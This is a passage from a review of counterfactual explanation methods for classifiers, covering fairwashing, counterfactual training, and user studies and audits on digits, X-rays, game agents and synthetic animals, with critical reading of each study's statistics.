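A theorem in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) strengthens the case for keeping the search on the data. For any classifier, one can construct another that agrees with it on all real data but has almost any chosen gradient-based explanation. Suppose all real data have x₂ = 0, and compare g(x) = x₁ with g̃(x) = x₁ + 100x₂, where a positive score means approval. The two models give every real applicant the same score. For an applicant at (−1, 0), the closest counterfactual under g raises x₁ by 1, while under g̃ it raises x₂ by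 0.01. A search that stays on the data gives the same answer for both. Images allow many such changes to a classifier, because a 20-dimensional manifold in a space of 784 pixels has 764 directions leading off it.

This is a good reason to ignore x₂ when explaining decisions about ordinary applicants, but a poor one if somebody could tamper with x₂ or if x₂ might not stay at zero in future data.

The defence also doesn't justify leaving out the mark. Every real 7 in that example has the mark, so it is part of the data manifold and is missing only from the learned one. Anyone who wants to know how f behaves on realistic inputs should want to see it. The defence therefore allows a generator to leave out noise, but not real features on which the classifier relies.

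An explanation can stay on the data manifold without being relevant to the classifier. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) points out that a random direction along the manifold looks structured but has nothing to do with the model. The paper concludes that an explanation has to reflect both the data and the model. One test it mentions is to replace the model's weights with random ones and check that the explanation changes. If a generator's counterfactuals stayed the same after this replacement, they would describe only the generator.

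*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) adds that a realistic change can still be adversarial. The decision boundaries of image classifiers have many small irregularities, and the smallest realistic change that flips the decision may exploit one of them. The paper lists DiVE, DiME and the flow method of Dombrowski and colleagues among the methods that don't guard against this.

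Some researchers include realism in their definition of faithfulness. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) calls a counterfactual faithful if it lies on the data manifold, realistic images close to it also belong to the new class, and the change from x to x′ points almost straight across the decision boundary. An unrealistic image can never be faithful under this definition, but it may be the most faithful one available under the definition used by Altmeyer and colleagues.

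The conditions can also conflict. If the direction across the boundary were random in pixel space, its cosine with any change along a flat 20-dimensional manifold would be at most about √(20/784), or 0.16, but the third condition requires almost 1. Nobody can check the conditions directly, so the paper uses substitutes, such as whether the change also flips the decision of a retrained model. This test would filter out noise specific to f, but also genuine mistakes that only f makes.

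Some of the disagreement comes from different purposes. In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) treat dependence on the classifier as a defect, because the classifier may have learned shortcuts. They generate medical counterfactuals without a classifier, by separating what healthy people and patients have in common from what is specific to each group, and swapping only the specific part. The result describes the disease as it appears in the data. A doctor might want this, but somebody auditing a classifier needs to find any shortcuts it has learned.

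### Methods that need no generator

Schut and colleagues' search uses the classifier's uncertainty to keep x′ realistic. By Bayes' rule, p(x′ | y′) is proportional to p(y′ | x′) p(x′). The classifier provides the first factor. For the second, they rely on an ensemble of networks, which tend to agree near the training data and disagree far from it.

The method measures uncertainty by the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction. Entropy is zero when the average gives the target class a probability of 1, which also minimises the ordinary prediction loss. The method therefore needs no separate uncertainty term and minimises only the prediction loss. At each step it changes the feature with the largest gradient by a fixed amount, and it stops when the average probability of the target class is high enough. Suppose one network gives a noisy image a 99% probability of being in the target class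 and another gives it 20%. A search using only the first network would stop there, but the average is 59.5%, so the search continues.

The results were better than those of the prototype method on IM1, the ratio of reconstruction errors, for which lower is better:

| Data | IM1, prototypes | IM1, low-uncertainty search | L1 distance, prototypes | L1 distance, low-uncertainty search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
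| MNIST | 1.12 | 0.98 | 47.7 | 38.3 |
| Breast cancer | 2.81 | 0.89 | 1.27 | 2.57 |
| Boston housing | 2.55 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 1.47 |

On the two tabular datasets, the search produced counterfactuals about twice as far from the original, so some of the improvement came from allowing larger changes. The digits it produced had less smooth strokes than real ones because it changes individual pixels. Increasing the size of the ensemble helped up to about ten networks. Adversarial training improved IM1 further but made the changes less sparse.

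The method assumes that the classifier's predicted probabilities reflect its uncertainty. A single overconfident network can assign 99% probability to a class when the input is noise, and the search then becomes equivalent to the adversarial attack that Schut and colleagues adapted. In Altmeyer and colleagues' tests on MNIST, the method reached the target class for at most 16% of images with any classifier, including ensembles. It also changed the images far less than in the original experiments, so the search may have stopped too early.

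Low uncertainty doesn't guarantee a plausible result, even with a good ensemble. If every network has learned to rely on the four-pixel mark, they will all classify a marked 9 as a 7. The search would then return the marked 9, which looks odd but accurately shows how the ensemble classifies images.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* instead finds the closest image that f already assigns to the target class and identifies a small set of its pixels that is sufficient for that classification. It then shifts a small patch of x towards those pixel values until f's decision on x changes, enlarging the patch if necessary. For a marked 7, the sufficient pixels would lie in the mark, so the method would probably expose it. However, the method finds these pixels by masking the rest of the image, usually with black. It therefore relies on f reacting sensibly to partly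 blacked-out images, which the "dog" example calls into question.

A different approach changes the classifier. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, argue that a model should be responsible for having plausible counterfactuals, so that nobody needs a generator to make them look plausible afterwards. Their training repeats these steps:

1. Pick some training inputs, a random target class y′ for each, and a real member x⁺ of that class.
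2. Search for a counterfactual x′ with the current classifier, usually with ECCCo.
3. Update the weights to classify the training data correctly while also reducing ℰ(x⁺ | y′) − ℰ(x′ | y′). This makes the real input more typical of the class in the classifier's eyes, and the counterfactual less so.
4. Use early points on the search path, where no feature has changed by more than a small limit, as adversarial examples with their original labels.

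Another term keeps the energies from growing too large. As the counterfactuals become more like real data, the two energies in step 3 balance out.

The researchers compared this with ordinary training on nine data sets. The table shows how much the average distance to real members of the target class fell, and the share of searches that reached that class.

| Data | Reduction in implausibility | Validity, ordinary training | Validity, counterfactual training |
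|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric circles (artificial) | 58.9% | 51% | 100% |
| California housing | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10.7% | 100% | 94% |
| Credit card defaults | 10.1% | 100% | 72% |
| MNIST | 6.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Census records | 0.2% (not significant) | 99% | 68% |

The improvement on real data is modest and is measured only on valid counterfactuals, so the credit card result leaves out the 28% of searches that failed after the new training. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that the training removes easy, adversarial solutions, and that longer searches would succeed more often. The classifiers became much more robust to attacks. Their accuracy on ordinary test data hardly changed, except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially.

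In one of their comparisons, plausibility improved less and was more likely to get worse when REVISE supplied the counterfactuals for training. The researchers had expected this, since a classifier can't learn much from counterfactuals that largely depend on a separate VAE.

With the four-pixel mark, REVISE could even do harm. ECCCo would turn a 9 into a marked 9, and step 3 would teach the classifier that such an image isn't a typical 7. REVISE would produce a clean 7 without the mark. Step 3 would then teach the classifier that clean 7s are less typical of the class, which would strengthen its reliance on the mark.

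Counterfactual training assumes that somebody can retrain the model and has access to its gradients. It worked even when used only for the second half of training, so an existing model may need only some fine-tuning. But as with adversarial training, the counterfactuals would then explain the retrained model rather than the original.

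## Tests with people and audits of real classifiers

Researchers seldom test counterfactual explanations on people. Delaney and colleagues cite a survey of 127 papers, of which only 36 included any user evaluation and about 7% compared different methods. Many papers rely on computed scores such as IM1 instead.

The existing tests also measure different outcomes. Some test whether people find an image realistic or sensible, some whether people can predict what the model will do, and a few whether people can find a real flaw in the model. Success on one doesn't guarantee success on another. For example, the crowd workers who judged Progressive Exaggeration's images recognised a growing smile but mostly missed the gender bias behind it.

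### How people edit misclassified images

Delaney and colleagues showed 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a network had misclassified, each with its predicted label and its correct one. The students made counterfactuals by drawing or erasing pixels to help the program label each digit correctly. The researchers told half of the students to make the smallest changes needed. They then used four methods to generate counterfactuals for the same digits and compared each result with the average of the 42 human edits.

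The students changed the digits significantly more than the plain search, the Contrastive Explanations Method or the prototype method did. Even students told to change as little as possible made larger edits than the plain search. REVISE, by contrast, made larger changes than the students did in L1 distance and about equal changes in Euclidean distance. Averaging probably makes the gap look smaller than it is, because an average of several edits can't be farther from the original than the edits are on average.

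The next table shows how well the edited digits fit their new class. The network's confidence in that class is averaged over repeated runs with some of its units randomly switched off. The last column gives the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier trained only on the 50 edited digits, as a percentage of the 75.6% accuracy it reaches when trained on 50 well-chosen real digits.

| Source of the edit | Confidence | IM1 (lower is better) | Local Outlier Factor score (higher is better) | Value as training data |
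|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 42.7% |
| Contrastive Explanations Method | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 43.2% |
| Prototypes | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.08 | 49.3% |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 1.04 | 0.32 | 45.8% |
| People | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 50.1% |

The network was far more confident about the human edits. The other columns give weaker support to the paper's conclusion that people's counterfactuals represent the new class better. The five sources have similar IM1 scores, REVISE has by far the best outlier score, and training on the human edits beats training on the prototype method's counterfactuals by less than one point. Averaging may also have helped the human edits, since it cancels individual quirks and leaves something closer to a typical digit.

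The researchers also used the network's gradients to measure how similar the edits were to class prototypes, and the human edits were the most similar. A pilot in which five people edited 30 quick sketches gave the same result. When the network had mistaken a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while REVISE failed and the other methods changed a few pixels imperceptibly.

This is good evidence that people don't think of a counterfactual as the smallest change to the pixels, but weaker evidence about which counterfactuals help them. The students knew the correct label and were repairing badly written digits, so it was natural to turn a poor 5 into a proper 5. They also seem to have worked without seeing the classifier's score, so they couldn't tell how small a change would have been enough. An engineer who wants to know why the network failed on a particular 5 might learn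 more from a smaller edit.

### Close or plausible counterfactuals in a learning game

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested whether plausible counterfactuals help people learn. Participants played a game in which they fed a pack of imaginary aliens by choosing how many leaves of each of five plants to serve. The pack grew in proportion to the amount of plant 2, but only if the meal also had one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5. Players didn't know this rule. After every second round, the game showed them meals that would have worked better. One group saw the better meal closest to their own, and the other saw only better meals that appeared in the model's training data.

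The researchers expected the plausible meals to help more, but the group given the closest counterfactuals had larger packs in the last two of the 12 rounds. This analysis included the 74 of 100 recruits who passed the quality checks. The evidence comes mostly from the final round. The paper seems to have swapped the test statistics for the two rounds, and when each is matched to its effect size, the difference in round 11 would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing 12 rounds.

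The better players were no better at explaining what they had learned. When asked which plants mattered, the group with the closest counterfactuals got 2.85 of five right on average and the other group got 3.21, a difference that was not significant. Guessing would give 2.5. Both groups also rated the explanations about equally useful, so a survey alone would have missed the difference in how well they played.

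The plausibility rule had little chance to help in this game, however, because every combination of leaves was possible. The researchers created gaps in the data by keeping a random sample that covered at most a third of the combinations, so the rule excluded good meals and moved the suggestions farther from what the player had chosen. In a loan application, the same rule might exclude an impossible value, such as a negative income. The experiment measures the disadvantage of larger changes for a learner, but not the benefit of avoiding impossible ones. It also didn't use a generative model.

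### Predicting a pneumonia classifier

In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested X-rays generated with an adapted CycleGAN. One generator learns to turn X-rays of healthy lungs into X-rays of lungs with pneumonia, and another learns to do the reverse, with a cycle loss to preserve everything else. The researchers added a loss that penalises a generated X-ray if the classifier doesn't assign it to the new class. This loss raised the share of generated X-rays that changed the classifier's decision from 37.8% to 94.7%. The method remains a common point of comparison. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* used it in 2026 alongside a diffusion method.

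In the user study, 118 people tried to predict the classifier's decisions on 12 X-rays, half of which it got wrong. Only eight of the participants had experience in health care. Each participant could move a slider that faded the X-ray into an explanation. One group saw counterfactuals. The other two saw maps that highlight the important parts of the image, made by LIME for one group and by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for the other. LRP traces a decision back through the network to individual pixels.

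The counterfactual group predicted the classifier's output much better than either of the other groups, by about 1.5 standard deviations. It was also more satisfied with its explanations, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. The LIME group predicted much worse than the counterfactual group but did not trust the system significantly less.

The size of the effect on prediction may be misleading, because the explanation reveals the answer. With only two classes, a counterfactual always shows the class that the classifier did not choose. If moving the slider makes the lungs cloudier, the classifier must have classified them as healthy. Someone who notices this can get nearly every answer right without knowing how the classifier would classify an X-ray shown without an explanation.

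Mertes and colleagues also asked participants to describe what the classifier pays attention to, and gave points for mentioning cloudy or clear lungs. The counterfactual group again did best. But the researchers counted cloudiness as correct because it defined the pneumonia class in the training data, and did not separately test whether the classifier used it. A CycleGAN trained on the same X-rays without the classifier would probably change cloudiness too, so participants could have scored points from images that contained no information about the classifier.

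A more convincing test shows people explanations first and then has them predict new cases without any. Delaney and colleagues' review of earlier work describes conflicting results from studies that included a group with no explanations, though these used tables rather than generated images. Counterfactuals improved predictions on new cases in a study of a simulated app that advises people on drinking and driving, but not in a study of one that advises people with diabetes on insulin, where participants followed the app's advice even when it was wrong. The review also describes a test of 26 people on classifying images of birds. Accuracy was 77.8% with counterfactual regions highlighted, 74.3% with ordinary highlighting and 71.1% with no explanation, but the group was too small for these differences to be significant.

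### Spotting a flawed game-playing agent

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, tested how realistic their explanations looked and whether they helped people find a real flaw. They trained two agents to play the video game Space Invaders, in which a ship shoots at rows of approaching aliens. One agent couldn't see its own ship because the researchers had hidden it, yet the two scored about equally well.

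The counterfactuals show how the screen would have to differ for the agent to choose another action. An encoder compresses the screen into a code, and a discriminator learns to predict the agent's action from that code. The encoder learns to prevent this by leaving out whatever determines the action. A generator then rebuilds the screen from the code and a list of action probabilities, so changing the probabilities changes the parts of the screen associated with them. To choose realistic probabilities, the method searches the latent space of a second autoencoder trained on the agent's internal activity.

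Thirty people rated how realistic screens looked, from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real screens averaged 4.97, the counterfactuals 4.00 and those from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93. Olson and colleagues found no significant difference between the first two, but real screens still scored almost a full point higher, so the result does not prove that people can't tell them apart.

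Another 60 people watched videos of both agents and said which one was malfunctioning. They then studied ten explanations for each agent and answered again. Half saw generated counterfactuals. The others saw real screens taken from 25 million recorded ones. Each was the screen most similar to the original, by the agent's internal representation, on which the agent took a different action.

| Explanation | Correct before | Correct after |
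|---|---|---|
| Generated counterfactuals | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Most similar real screens | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

After seeing the generated counterfactuals, 60% of that group also identified what the agent couldn't see, which none of them had done from the videos. The real screens were realistic but often differed from the original in many ways. Some had a different number of aliens, and in one example the ship had moved, which hid the flaw. The generated images were less realistic but more useful here, because they didn't change irrelevant details. Kuhl and colleagues' plausible meals, which also came from real data, may have had the same problem as the real screens.

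Participants had help besides the explanations. Before they gave their final answer, the software showed them a chart of how often they had said each agent paid attention to each object, and several named this chart as the main influence on their decision.

Most of these counterfactuals were probably invalid. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, later fed such images back to the two agents, and the action changed as requested in only 17% to 18% of cases. Their test may have been too harsh, because the agents normally receive four successive frames and the researchers gave them the same frame four times, which removes all movement. But their own GAN method reached 70% for the normal agent and 53% for the flawed one under the same conditions.

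People could still find the flaw because the ship never moved in any of the flawed agent's counterfactuals. To reveal this kind of flaw, the generator only has to leave unchanged what the agent ignores, and the new image doesn't have to change the agent's decision. A flaw in how an agent uses something it does see would be harder to find this way.

Huber and colleagues therefore tried a harder task with three agents that played Pacman for different rewards, such as eating ghosts or avoiding them. Participants had to pick the object that mattered most to each agent. They scored an average of 0.80 out of three without counterfactuals, 1.18 with Olson and colleagues' method and 1.65 with the new one. Some of this difference could come from exclusions, because the researchers removed people who never looked at a counterfactual, a rule that couldn't apply to the group without any. The analysis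 included all 30 people in that group and 23 of 30 in the group with the new method.

Better understanding didn't make participants more satisfied or help them choose the right agent for a task, such as scoring the most points. Choosing an agent also requires knowing which strategy works best in Pacman. People who saw Olson and colleagues' counterfactuals rated their explanations at 3.20 out of 5, significantly below the 3.77 from people who saw only ordinary screens. A one-sided test of whether the new method increased satisfaction gave a p-value of 0.996, meaning the ratings leaned strongly the other way. Some participants complained about visual artefacts. Satisfaction and understanding moved in opposite directions here, whereas they rose together in the pneumonia study.

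### Finding biases in an image classifier

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) compared counterfactuals with a much simpler alternative. They generated pictures of two kinds of abstract animal, made of blocks, that differ in leg position. They also made the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks partly predict its kind. Participants had to judge whether each of five attributes was relevant to a classifier trained on these pictures.

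The classifier was an invertible network that also generated the counterfactuals, so no separate generative model could distort them. One group saw these counterfactuals. A second group saw a grid of 50 pictures, sorted into five columns by the classifier's score. A third saw "concepts", picture regions that an algorithm had grouped. The table shows the share of correct answers from the 192 people in the final analysis.

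| Attribute | Counterfactuals | Sorted grid | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of legs (relevant) | 100.0% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Colour of animal (relevant) | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Shape of blocks (relevant) | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| All five | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

Counterfactuals did not do significantly better than the grid overall, but they did help people notice the colour bias. In the grid, both kinds of animal came in several colours, and many participants decided that colour couldn't matter unless all animals of one kind shared it. A counterfactual changes the colour of a single animal, which makes a weak tendency easier to see.

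But the counterfactuals also led some people to believe that the background mattered. Sixt and colleagues used a separate network to measure how much each attribute changed between images. The background changed by only 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour. Even so, 21 participants mentioned the background change, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. A generator that makes larger unnecessary changes, as CounterFlow does, could mislead people more often.

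Those 12 people weren't entirely wrong. The researchers had determined which attributes were relevant by changing one at a time and rerunning the classifier. Changing the background altered 2.6% of its decisions, not far below the 3.9% for the shape of the blocks. The researchers counted the background as irrelevant because its effect had no consistent direction.

Much of the conflict between this result and the pneumonia study probably comes from what each compared counterfactuals with. A sorted grid shows people how the classifier treats many different inputs, which a map of highlighted regions does not. The concept group scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so an explanation can leave people worse off than none. The pneumonia study had no group that saw no explanations, so we can't tell how much of its large effect came from good counterfactuals and how much from confusing maps.

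### Audits of medical classifiers

Unlike the researchers who planted flaws in their experiments, auditors of a classifier already in use don't know in advance which flaws it has, so they need another way to check what they infer from the counterfactuals.

*CheXplaining in Style* (2022) applied a method based on StylEx to chest X-ray classifiers and had radiologists at a university hospital assess whether the counterfactuals were clinically relevant. Such assessments are useful, but a poor rating can mean either a bad explanation or a bad classifier. If a classifier relies on a text marker that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays, a radiologist would rightly call a counterfactual that changes the marker clinically irrelevant, even though it is faithful. A counterfactual that changes the lungs instead might get a better rating.

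Another test is whether explanations help doctors recognise the model's mistakes. In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), two radiologists rated, on a five-point scale, how confident they were that each of 240 predictions was correct. They saw each prediction once with traditional highlighting and once with an animated counterfactual. The study focused on false positives, which matters because a useful explanation should raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones, not just make every prediction more persuasive. With only two readers, the study can't show how radiologists in general would respond.

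The most direct check is to test the suspected attribute on the classifier without the generator, as Sixt and colleagues did when they changed one attribute at a time. If counterfactuals suggest that the text marker matters, an auditor can cover it in real X-rays and see whether the decisions change. This works less well for an attribute such as lung texture, which is hard to change by hand without altering anything else. The auditor could then look for real X-rays that differ mainly in that texture, although there may not be many.

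Counterfactuals aren't always necessary to find a serious bias. Sixt and colleagues give the example of Twitter's automatic image cropping, where users discovered from the results alone that it favoured white people over people of colour. Finding a bias also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, participants judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.
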